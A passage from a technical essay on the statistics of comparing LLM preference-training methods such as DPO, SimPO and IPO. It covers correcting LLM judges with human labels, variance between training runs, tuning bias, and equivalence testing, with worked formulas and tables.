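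Prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo recommends, usually makes better use of the same data. It starts from the judge's average over all prompts and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labeled ones. A weight on the judge's scores, estimated from the data, shrinks toward zero if the judge is uninformative. With enough labels, the result is therefore no less precise than the human labels alone. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies this to common statistical tests and estimates the effective number of human labels as

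$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

where $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of judged items and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With 30 human labels, 300 judged items and $\rho^2=0.4$, the effective number is 47. The judge has added the equivalent of 17 human labels. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

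In the essay example, correction with 30 human labels per topic removed the false difference (*p* = 0.31). Correction can also recover a real difference that the judge misses. In a simulated comparison on 60 items, a new system prompt improved answer quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but made the answers shorter, and a judge that favored longer answers rated the two versions about equally. After correction with human labels on 15 of the items, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

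The labeled prompts must be a random sample, people must label both methods' answers to them, and nobody may use them to tune the judge. Otherwise the labels will give a wrong estimate of the judge's errors on the remaining prompts.

For pairwise verdicts near 50%, the correlation $\rho$ is simply $1-2e$. The quantity that determines the cost of random error therefore also determines how many human labels a judge can save. For a true margin of five points, and with unlimited judge verdicts, the formula gives:

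| Judge's accuracy | $\rho^2$ | Value of each human label | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 1 | 785 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 710 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.6 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.8 | 280 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 150 |

An 80% accurate judge used without correction needs 2,180 verdicts and no human labels, but the result is trustworthy only if its bias is well below the margin. Removing that assumption requires about 500 human labels, or more than 3,000 at a margin of two points.

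Human labels also reflect personal preferences. On the summaries with expert ratings, Anand found that individual experts disagreed about particular systems more than language model judges did, relative to the real differences between the systems. Crowd workers disagreed even more. Correcting a judge with labels from one or two annotators may replace its preferences with theirs.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the simplest case, the judge answers two-option questions itself and marks the model right when they agree. If both have accuracy $p$, the highest possible $\rho^2$ is $(2p-1)/(2p)$, so each human label is worth at most $2p$ labels collected without the judge, or 1.6 at 80% accuracy.

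Arawjo's simulations show a gain of more than two, about 2.3 times at $\rho^2=0.6$. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't rule out larger savings when the judge is better than the model under test. That may be the case in many alignment papers, which often use a strong proprietary model to judge checkpoints with 8 billion parameters. However, preference prompts have no answer key for comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's, and for them the practical limit is how often the judge agrees with humans on close pairs.

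Using human labels to estimate the judge's error rates once, then reusing those rates in later comparisons, could further reduce the need for human labels. Feng and colleagues found that their test would be considerably more powerful if the error rates were already known. But a fair comparison still needs some human labels on a new training method's own answers, because the method can change the style of the answers and, with it, the judge's error rates.

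## The case for repeating the training run

With enough human labels, a corrected judge can establish which of two checkpoints people prefer. But that doesn't show which training method will work better for readers who train their own models, because they will use a different seed (the number that fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples) and possibly different data.

### The floor under a single run

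If checkpoints trained with the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each method gives a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the evaluation uses. The minimum detectable effect is then at least 7.9 points, which is larger than the effects most alignment papers claim.

With a perfect judge and unlimited prompts, the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference Δ is

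$$m\approx\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\Delta^2}$$

or about $15.7\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/\Delta^2$ at the usual 5% level and 80% power.

| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Smallest detectable difference with one run each | Runs per method to detect 3 points | Runs per method to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2 | 16 |
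| 2 | 7.9 | 7 | 63 |
| 3.6 | 14.3 | 23 | 204 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 44 | 393 |

The formula assumes the standard deviation is known. Researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs, which raises the number of runs needed per method by about one, from seven to eight.

The last row is the case Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models. Verma calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, confirming a two-point gain takes about 99 runs per method, and says that almost nobody does that many.

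A single run per method still provides some evidence. Suppose the true differences between DPO variants have a standard deviation of one point, and repeated runs of the same variant have a standard deviation of two points. If one variant leads another by three points with one run each, the best estimate of its true lead is about 0.3 points. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.6 points instead, the best estimate would be about 1.7 points.

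### How much runs vary in practice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports one of the few measurements of how much scores on preference benchmarks vary between training runs. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model five times each with DPO, SimPO and IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points for DPO and 3.6 for both SimPO and IPO. On IFEval, it was below one point for all three.

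IPO gained 30.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the starting model, and SimPO gained 27.3. The paper calls the training highly stable, which is fair for a comparison with the starting model. But with five runs each, the 3.1-point gap between IPO and SimPO is only about 1.4 standard errors, and detecting a true gap of that size would take about 22 runs each.

Results vary even when the seed is fixed. Five DPO runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 on IFEval. The researchers attribute this to hardware and software effects, such as rounding errors that depend on the order of operations. Some of it may be generation noise, since each checkpoint generates its own answers.

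Papers often report a method's stability without measuring how much its results vary between training runs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses AlpacaEval's standard errors, which reflect variation between prompts. By that measure, DPO's 16.8% is 2.0 standard errors above SimPO's 13.2%. If the paper's training runs varied as much as those in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the gap would be 0.9 standard errors.

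*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) studied online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the model as it trains. Lee and colleagues ran each setup three times and measured the win rate against the starting model. When models from the GPT-5 family labeled the pairs and judged the results, the standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to about 5 points. When smaller reward models did both jobs, some runs collapsed, and the standard deviation reached 39 points.

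The study compared two ways of choosing training pairs, at random or by the model's uncertainty. In one fragile setup, random choice lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Uncertainty-based choice lowered it by 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The methods differed mainly in how often they failed, which can't be measured from a single run of each. If a method fails one time in three, eight runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

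An occasional failure may also explain the variation between runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by accuracy. Then they retrained one 35-billion-parameter configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The model that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

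The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. For 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

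One accuracy effect held up across 15 separately trained models, where a change to the training recipe made a difference of 6.9 points (*p* = 0.0008). The models covered more than one configuration, so an experiment that varies several things at once can still provide replication for each of them. Some other measurements hardly depended on the seed. For example, all three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words.

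*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a study of another low-resource language, shows how the choice of error bar changes the conclusion. It scored models by how closely their text matched a reference. Scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points, while the choice of test items contributed a standard error of about half a point. In an item-by-item comparison of the trained models, an 8-billion-parameter model was slightly better than a 3-billion-parameter one. Intervals that accounted for variation between seeds showed no difference between any of the models on the same measure. Both results can hold because the first analysis concerns the particular models that were trained, while the second concerns what the same training would produce if repeated.

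Detecting a large effect takes few training runs. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO improved a score by 0.089 over supervised fine-tuning, and the improvement had a standard deviation of only 0.010 across five seeds, so three seeds would have been plenty. The paper subtracted the two scores within each seed, which cancels the random variation the two training stages share, much as comparing methods on the same prompts cancels differences in prompt difficulty.

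*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight seeds and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the data and from a residual that neither the data nor the seed explained. Re-evaluating a checkpoint always gave the same score, so the residual must come from training too. The case for repeating runs therefore holds despite the small seed effect, because an individual run could still be lucky even though no seed was consistently lucky across datasets. Since the data also contributed to the variance, a repeat should include generating new data when the method generates its own.

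*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposed the Multi-Bootstrap to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. It repeatedly resamples both the training runs and the test examples, and recalculates the difference between methods each time. With very few runs, the interval tends to be too narrow. Resampling three runs, for example, underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average.

### A study of 240 training runs

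*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* repeated training runs for a large family of methods, covering about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on GSM8K's math problems and then answered its 1,319 test problems. They always gave their most probable answer and a program graded it, so generation and judging added almost no noise.

The largest experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Eleven variants scored higher, but none of their leads was significant after a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but its *p*-value of 0.013 did not meet the corrected threshold of 0.0026. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, which was the only significant difference.

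The paper concludes that changing the loss function gains about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. It claims that five runs per variant give 80% power to detect a one-point effect, which it equates with 0.8 standard deviations. Both claims are wrong, because one point is 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation, and the smallest effect that five runs per variant can detect with that power is about 2.0 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, at the ordinary 5% level. At the corrected threshold, it is about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points. A variant that was truly one point better would have had less than a 1% chance of passing that threshold, and detecting it reliably would take about 150 runs per variant.

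This result therefore neither establishes nor rules out a true lead for ORPO. The interval for that lead, adjusted for the 19 comparisons, runs from about −2 to +10 points. A researcher who had planned to test only ORPO could have called the same result significant. If both methods varied as much as DPO did, about 12 runs of each would be enough to detect a true lead of 4.1 points.

The same data suggest that the variants do differ. Without the two worst methods, the averages of the remaining 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 were equally good, chance would produce only about 1.1. A standard analysis of variance gives an F statistic of about 5, far larger than chance would explain. This analysis pools 90 runs, so it has much more power than comparing five runs of one method with five of another. It can't identify which variants beat DPO, but it implies that the methods'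 true scores have a standard deviation of about two points, twice the paper's figure.

All of this assumes that the five runs were really different. In the study's first round of experiments, changing the seed changed nothing for almost all of the supervised and preference-based methods. This happened because PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples, uses seed 0 unless a program gives it another, and the study's code didn't. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

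The author fixed the fault and retrained five methods three times each at that size. The three new DPO runs averaged 49.1%, and all of them scored below the old one. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The earlier "replications" had been one fairly lucky run counted three times. This produced an apparent standard deviation of zero, which would have made any gap between methods look significant.

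In the experiment with 20 methods, 12 ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, according to the appendix. If the runs were identical, they should have produced identical models, which should get the same score when nothing is sampled at random. Yet every method's accuracy varied, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the losses and the accuracies came from different runs. DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, the power calculation and the analysis of variance are all provisional until someone explains the discrepancy.

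The study's other main finding is that the ranking of methods changes with model size. The table shows results for the retrained models at 1.5 billion parameters. The lenient column also counts correct answers in the wrong format.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict grading (%) | 7 billion parameters, strict grading (%) | 7 billion parameters, lenient grading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
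| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten pairs of methods swap places between the two model sizes. But the results at 7 billion parameters come from before the fix, so there is in effect one run per method. Nobody measured how much runs vary at that size. If they vary by two points, SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could be due to chance. SimPO's rise from last to first also depends largely on formatting, since it is fourth under lenient grading. The fall of supervised fine-tuning from first to last is better supported because it happens under both grading rules, though its distance from DPO shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7.

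The larger models also differed in using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Comparisons at 3 billion parameters found little difference between LoRA and full training, but they were mostly single runs, and two ordinary DPO runs at that size scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

### Tuning and picking the best checkpoint

Run variance also inflates gains when researchers tune a new method more than its baseline. Suppose they train the new method with ten equally good settings and the baseline once. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will average 3.1 points above the method's true level. With 20 settings, the difference is 3.7 points.

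Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh prompts, the usual remedy, removes only the part of the bonus that comes from luck with the prompts. The checkpoint may really be three points better than others trained with the same setting, and it would then keep that lead on fresh prompts. To find out whether the *setting* is better, the researchers have to train it again with new seeds. Giving the baseline the same number of tries also helps, because both methods then get a similar bonus.

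*ActiveUltraFeedback* tuned DPO, IPO and SimPO on the same benchmarks it reported, and trained the chosen settings with five seeds. Repeating the training run protects against choosing a setting because of one lucky run, but not against choosing one that happens to suit the benchmark prompts.

Using default settings for every method, as in the experiment with 20 methods, avoids unequal effort but can still be unfair. SimPO's loss depends on how much more probable the preferred answer is per token, multiplied by β, and on a target margin γ. With the study's values, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the model meets the target only when the preferred answer's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Few pairs of sensible answers could meet that, so SimPO's poor result may partly reflect its settings. (They can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO came first at 7 billion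 parameters with the same values.)

A researcher can also choose among checkpoints saved during a single run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared results from one late checkpoint with averages over six. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, half of the 12 comparisons changed sign, and one gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. No comparison changed sign on the paper's average score across other tasks.

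Averaging neighboring checkpoints makes evaluation results steadier, and it helped Wang distinguish two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. But chance differences between runs can affect all of a run's checkpoints, so the average still describes only one run of the method.

Picking the best checkpoint may bring little benefit. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that choosing a checkpoint by its answers to validation questions worked better than choosing by its loss, but could not establish that it beat keeping the last checkpoint. Measuring the gain on the same questions used for selection could exaggerate it, so the paper recommends fixing the choice before testing on new questions. In a comparison of methods, the same selection rule should also apply to the baseline.

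### Deploying a checkpoint

Users deploy a checkpoint rather than a training method, which is the obvious objection to repeating the training run. This objection holds for someone choosing between two released models, and a developer who trains ten models and ships the best also gets a real benefit.

The reply doesn't help most readers of a methods paper, or a developer deciding how to train the next model, because they would be using the method in a new training run, without the original run's luck.

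Even these readers don't always need statistical significance. If one method is truly a point better and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the better method wins a single-run comparison 64% of the time. Choosing the winner is better than choosing at random, and a wrong choice loses only a point. This is a reasonable way to choose between two methods that are equally cheap and simple, but a single-run win is weak support for a paper's claim of improvement or for adopting a more expensive method.

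Cost is a better objection to repeating the training, but the cost depends heavily on the model's size. The 100 runs of DPO and its variants took about 30 GPU-hours, or roughly $90 at the study's prices, while a single DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about six GPU-hours. Researchers can repeat small runs cheaply. But if the ranking of methods changes with model size, as that study suggests, even a hundred small runs per method may not show which one to use for a large model.

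## The case that the methods barely differ

More prompts, better prompts, better judges and repeated training are worth the money only if the methods differ enough to matter. Many published gains may come only from tuning a new method more carefully than its baseline.

### Eight methods tuned alike

Gorbatovski and colleagues have the best evidence for this view. They trained all eight methods from the same fine-tuned starting model and gave each a β to tune. This required modifying ORPO and a simpler relative, ASFT, which normally combine fine-tuning with preference learning and have no β. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates and reported the best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

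These adjustments mattered more than the choice between most of the methods. A separate fine-tuning stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. On a summarization task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points. A comparison between a well-tuned method and ASFT at its default setting would have shown a large gain that had little to do with the loss functions.

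The researchers tested instruction following with two Llama models and Mistral 7B. They also had the smaller Llama model summarize 500 Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference. The table gives the Llama win rates in percent, with standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and 95% intervals for Arena-Hard.

| Method | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
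|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.6 | 5.0 (0.34) | 1.4 (−0.4, +0.4) | 10.3 (0.54) | 2.6 (−0.5, +0.6) |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 (0.58) | 6.8 (−1.0, +0.9) | 26.8 (0.77) | 19.0 (−1.9, +1.8) |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 (0.60) | 6.8 (−1.0, +1.1) | 28.2 (0.83) | 19.1 (−1.6, +1.5) |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 (0.44) | 6.4 (−1.0, +1.1) | 27.7 (0.77) | 21.5 (−1.9, +1.9) |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 (0.50) | 6.6 (−1.0, +1.1) | 28.3 (0.71) | 20.9 (−2.0, +2.0) |
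| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 (0.53) | 6.0 (−1.0, +0.9) | 23.2 (0.76) | 17.3 (−1.8, +1.8) |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 (0.53) | 5.1 (−0.7, +0.8) | 23.2 (0.80) | 15.1 (−1.5, +1.6) |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 (0.57) | 4.8 (−0.9, +0.9) | 23.2 (0.82) | 15.2 (−1.5, +1.6) |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 (0.55) | 5.1 (−0.9, +0.9) | 20.8 (0.79) | 13.5 (−1.6, +1.5) |

On AlpacaEval 2, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO score within 1.5 points of one another at 8 billion parameters. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.66 points, about what evaluation noise alone would produce. ORPO's 1.4-point lead over DPO depends on one good setting. DPO leads by 0.5 points when each method's three best settings are averaged.

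Still, four scores are weak evidence that the true differences are tiny. If the methods' true scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, results this close together would occur about one time in twenty. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also suggests that the differences are small, though its null result came from a weak test. It attributes about 1 point of accuracy to the loss function, 10 to the broader type of training and 50 to model size.

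### The difference that remains

After tuning, one difference remained, between methods with pairwise losses and those with pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other four have pointwise losses, with a separate term for each answer. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both benchmarks, and the average gap was about five points.

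Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and if the type of loss made no difference, each division would be equally likely to show the largest gap. The actual division showed the largest gap, so *p* is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can give. *p* would be the same if the pairwise methods took the top four places by only a tenth of a point each.

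The result was also 0.014 for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates and for MT-Bench with a different judge. All four results come from the same eight checkpoints, so they aren't independent confirmations. The comparison has more power than one between ORPO and DPO because each type of loss has four separately trained checkpoints, so one lucky run can't produce the whole gap.

The type of loss could matter because it affects whether training changes the overall level of scores on a prompt. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so a pairwise loss doesn't directly push the level up or down. A pointwise loss does. ASFT, for example, pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the two pushes balance only when the probabilities sum to one. If both answers to a prompt start with unusually high scores, the model uses some of its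 capacity to correct the level instead of learning which answer is better.

The researchers reproduced this with tiny neural networks on artificial data, using 1,000 random seeds per setting. Both types of loss did equally well when the scores had no prompt-specific shift. With a shift, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but the gap closed in networks with more than four.

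They also compared the methods on math problems, which can be graded without a judge. With Qwen models, the pairwise methods led by an average of 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 14 billion. In the cleanest comparison, they used the same scoring formula in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version scored 2.4 points higher with one formula and 0.9 points higher with another.

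Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that quality depends mainly on the type of loss and secondarily on the scoring formula. But their second formula, taken from a method called f-DPO, scored 4.4 points below DPO even with a pairwise loss, and below all four ordinary pointwise methods. So a poor formula can reduce quality more than a pointwise loss does.

### Ceilings and floors

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is clearest for the 8-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to capacity, as in the toy experiment. Any model can learn everything it needs on an easy task, they argue, and a small model can't take advantage of the better loss on a hard one. The benchmarks may also be part of the explanation, because prompts that nearly every model wins or loses provide little information about differences between models.

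In the summarization test, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. With 500 samples, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 1.8 points, assuming independence, and a minimum detectable effect of about 5 points. These methods lost only about 9% of comparisons, so one of them would have to eliminate more than half of its losses for the test to reliably detect the improvement.

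Near the bottom of the scale, the same difference in quality produces a smaller gap in points. On Arena-Hard, the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods was 4.9 points for the larger model and only 1.4 for the smaller one. In log-odds, the scale of the logistic models, these gaps are 0.33 and 0.25, so most of the apparent shrinkage is a floor effect. The pairwise methods took the top four places with the smaller model too, on both Arena-Hard and raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates (*p* = 0.014 for each), although the paper describes those results as showing no clear separation.

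The length-controlled scores fit the capacity explanation better. On those scores, the gap fell from 5.1 points to 0.5, or from 0.27 to 0.05 in log-odds, which a floor effect can't explain.

### Studies that named a winner

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks, starting from pretrained, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. It concluded that KTO consistently beat the others.

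They reported one result per method in each setup, without error bars, and used a single learning rate and β = 0.1 throughout. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned methods on Mistral 7B with the same preference data, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. KTO may have won partly because β = 0.1 happened to suit it.

Their results also favor KTO less clearly than their conclusion suggests. On MT-Bench, with the instruction-tuned model, IPO scored 7.60, while KTO and DPO both scored 7.51. On seven reasoning benchmarks, they list an average of 68.8 for KTO and 65.6 for DPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.3. KTO's remaining half-point lead comes from a set of 190 questions on causal judgment, where it got 12 more right than DPO, and DPO has the higher average when that set is excluded.

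KTO's advantage on the math benchmark GSM8K is harder to dismiss. It beat DPO by 4.1, 4.7 and 6.1 points in the three setups. Luck in training is unlikely to explain all three gaps, but a poorly chosen β for DPO could. The 240-run study found that DPO beat KTO on the same benchmark at 7 billion parameters, though with a different model and different training data.

Other rankings also conflict. SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard in the table above but lost to it in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, and IPO beat both in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Such conflicts could arise by chance if the methods are equally good, or because the better method depends on the model, the data and the settings. They are good evidence against any claim that one method is best in general, but they do little to show that the methods are equal in a particular setting.

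### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

It is tempting to look down a column of overlapping intervals and conclude that the methods are the same. On raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, the 8-billion-parameter ORPO checkpoint scored 28.6% and the DPO one 23.7%. Their 95% intervals are 26.0 to 31.2 and 21.2 to 26.1, which overlap slightly. Yet the difference is 2.7 standard errors (*p* = 0.007). The two standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their sum, so checking for overlap is too strict a test. (Controlling for length cuts ORPO's lead to 1.4 points, so the judge may mostly have been rewarding longer answers.)

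The opposite mistake is to take a small measured difference as proof that the true difference is small. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, IPO and ORPO are 0.07 points apart, but the difference has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a true gap of more than a point in either direction would also fit the data.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims by developers in the neighboring field of model compression that a shrunken model performs as well as the original. None of the developers had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

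### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least some margin *m*, and the data have to rule that out. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, goes back to Schuirmann in 1987, according to *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021). For a head-to-head comparison of method B with DPO and a margin of one point, it works like this:

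1. Before seeing any results, the researcher decides that the methods count as equivalent if B's true win rate is between 49% and 51%.
2. One test asks whether the win rate is above 49%, and the other whether it is below 51%. Each uses the 5% level, so the measured rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit.
3. If both tests succeed, the methods are equivalent within one point. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 49% and 51%.

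The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on one side only. The true win rate can't be both below 49% and above 51%, so the two chances of error don't sum to 10%.

If the methods are truly equal, the number of verdicts needed is

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{4m^2}=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{4\times0.01^2}\approx 21{,}400$$

The second number is 1.282, not the 0.84 from earlier, because chance can make the measured difference either too high or too low to show equivalence. To keep the total risk of failing to show equivalence at 20%, the researcher must allow only 10% in each direction. Singh's sample-size formula uses 0.84, which gives 60% power when the true difference is zero. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model disagreed on 17.7% of questions. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would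 take 2,730 questions, but 80% power would require about 3,780.

| Margin (points) | Verdicts to detect a difference this large | Verdicts to show equivalence if the methods are equal | Verdicts to show equivalence if they differ by half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,600 | 21,400 | 61,800 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 5,350 | 15,500 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 2,380 | 6,870 |
| 5 | 785 | 860 | 2,470 |

With 21,400 verdicts, B passes if its measured win rate is between 49.6% and 50.4%. With fewer than about 6,800, the 90% interval is wider than the band from 49% to 51%, so even a measured rate of exactly 50% fails. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are therefore too few to show equivalence within one point.

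Sometimes a reader needs only one of the two tests. SimPO takes less memory to train than DPO, so someone short of memory might choose it as long as it isn't more than a point worse. Checking that takes about 15,500 verdicts, and 0.84 is the right value to use in the sample-size calculation for this one-sided test.

Existing results can still bound the difference between two methods. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) works backwards from the data to the tightest margin they support, which is the size of the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For ORPO and DPO on Arena-Hard, that is 1.9 + 1.645 × 1.4, or 4.2 points. For IPO and ORPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, it is 1.9 points, and a prompt-by-prompt analysis might reduce it to about 1.3. At 8 billion parameters, the data don't show any two of the eight methods to be within one point of each other on that benchmark.

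### When a bad test makes methods look equal

A noisy judge makes real differences harder to detect, so equivalence becomes easier to claim. Given enough verdicts, a judge that flipped a coin would make every pair of methods look equivalent. An unbiased judge that is 80% accurate shrinks a true one-point difference to 0.6 points, so the equivalence limits must narrow to 49.4% and 50.6%, which raises the number of verdicts needed to about 59,500. Prompts that are too easy or too hard also shrink the measured difference.

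An equivalence claim therefore needs evidence that the test would have detected a difference. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) provides this by training models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers and checking how much of the change the test detects. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. An alignment researcher could likewise compare DPO with a deliberately undertrained version of itself. The fine-tuning-only row in the table by Gorbatovski and colleagues provides a partial check of this kind, but its gap from DPO is so large that almost any benchmark would detect it.

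A claim about training methods also has to account for variation between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, showing that two methods are equivalent within one point takes about 18 runs of each, even with unlimited prompts.

### Choosing the margin

Any two results count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five variants of a model design in pairs. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training objective, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent.

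Researchers should set the margin before seeing the results, based on how large a difference would matter to someone choosing a method. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified a margin of three points on a 100-point scale partly by noting that human raters typically disagree by more than that. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), by contrast, suggested a margin of seven points after the results were in, and the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

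For alignment methods, one point on AlpacaEval 2 is a reasonable margin if the new method needs extra training or more data. A one-point margin is too wide when scores are close to zero. The smaller Llama model scored about 5% to 7% on Arena-Hard, so one point there is roughly a sixth of its score.

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to an average. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In a preliminary run, Kaplan likewise found that the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't move although two of them had clearly shifted. Models trained with two alignment methods could also split their head-to-head comparisons evenly while one writes better code and the other gives better advice.

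## Do selected prompts separate near-identical models?

If two training methods differ by only a point or two, a benchmark has to separate nearly identical models. The arguments for choosing better prompts and for using more prompts conflict most in this case. Developers usually check short tests by ranking many models of very different ability, but comparing training methods involves checkpoints that began as the same model.

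### What a high rank correlation leaves out

Suppose a full benchmark ranks 100 models, and a short version swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. The short version puts all 50 of these pairs in the wrong order, but the rank correlation between the two lists is still 0.9994 because no model has moved more than one place.

A more realistic short test adds a random error to each model's score, here with a standard deviation of 5 points. How well it reproduces the full ranking depends on how widely the models are spread:

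| Standard deviation of the models' true scores (points) | Correlation with the true scores | Chance of ordering two random models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |

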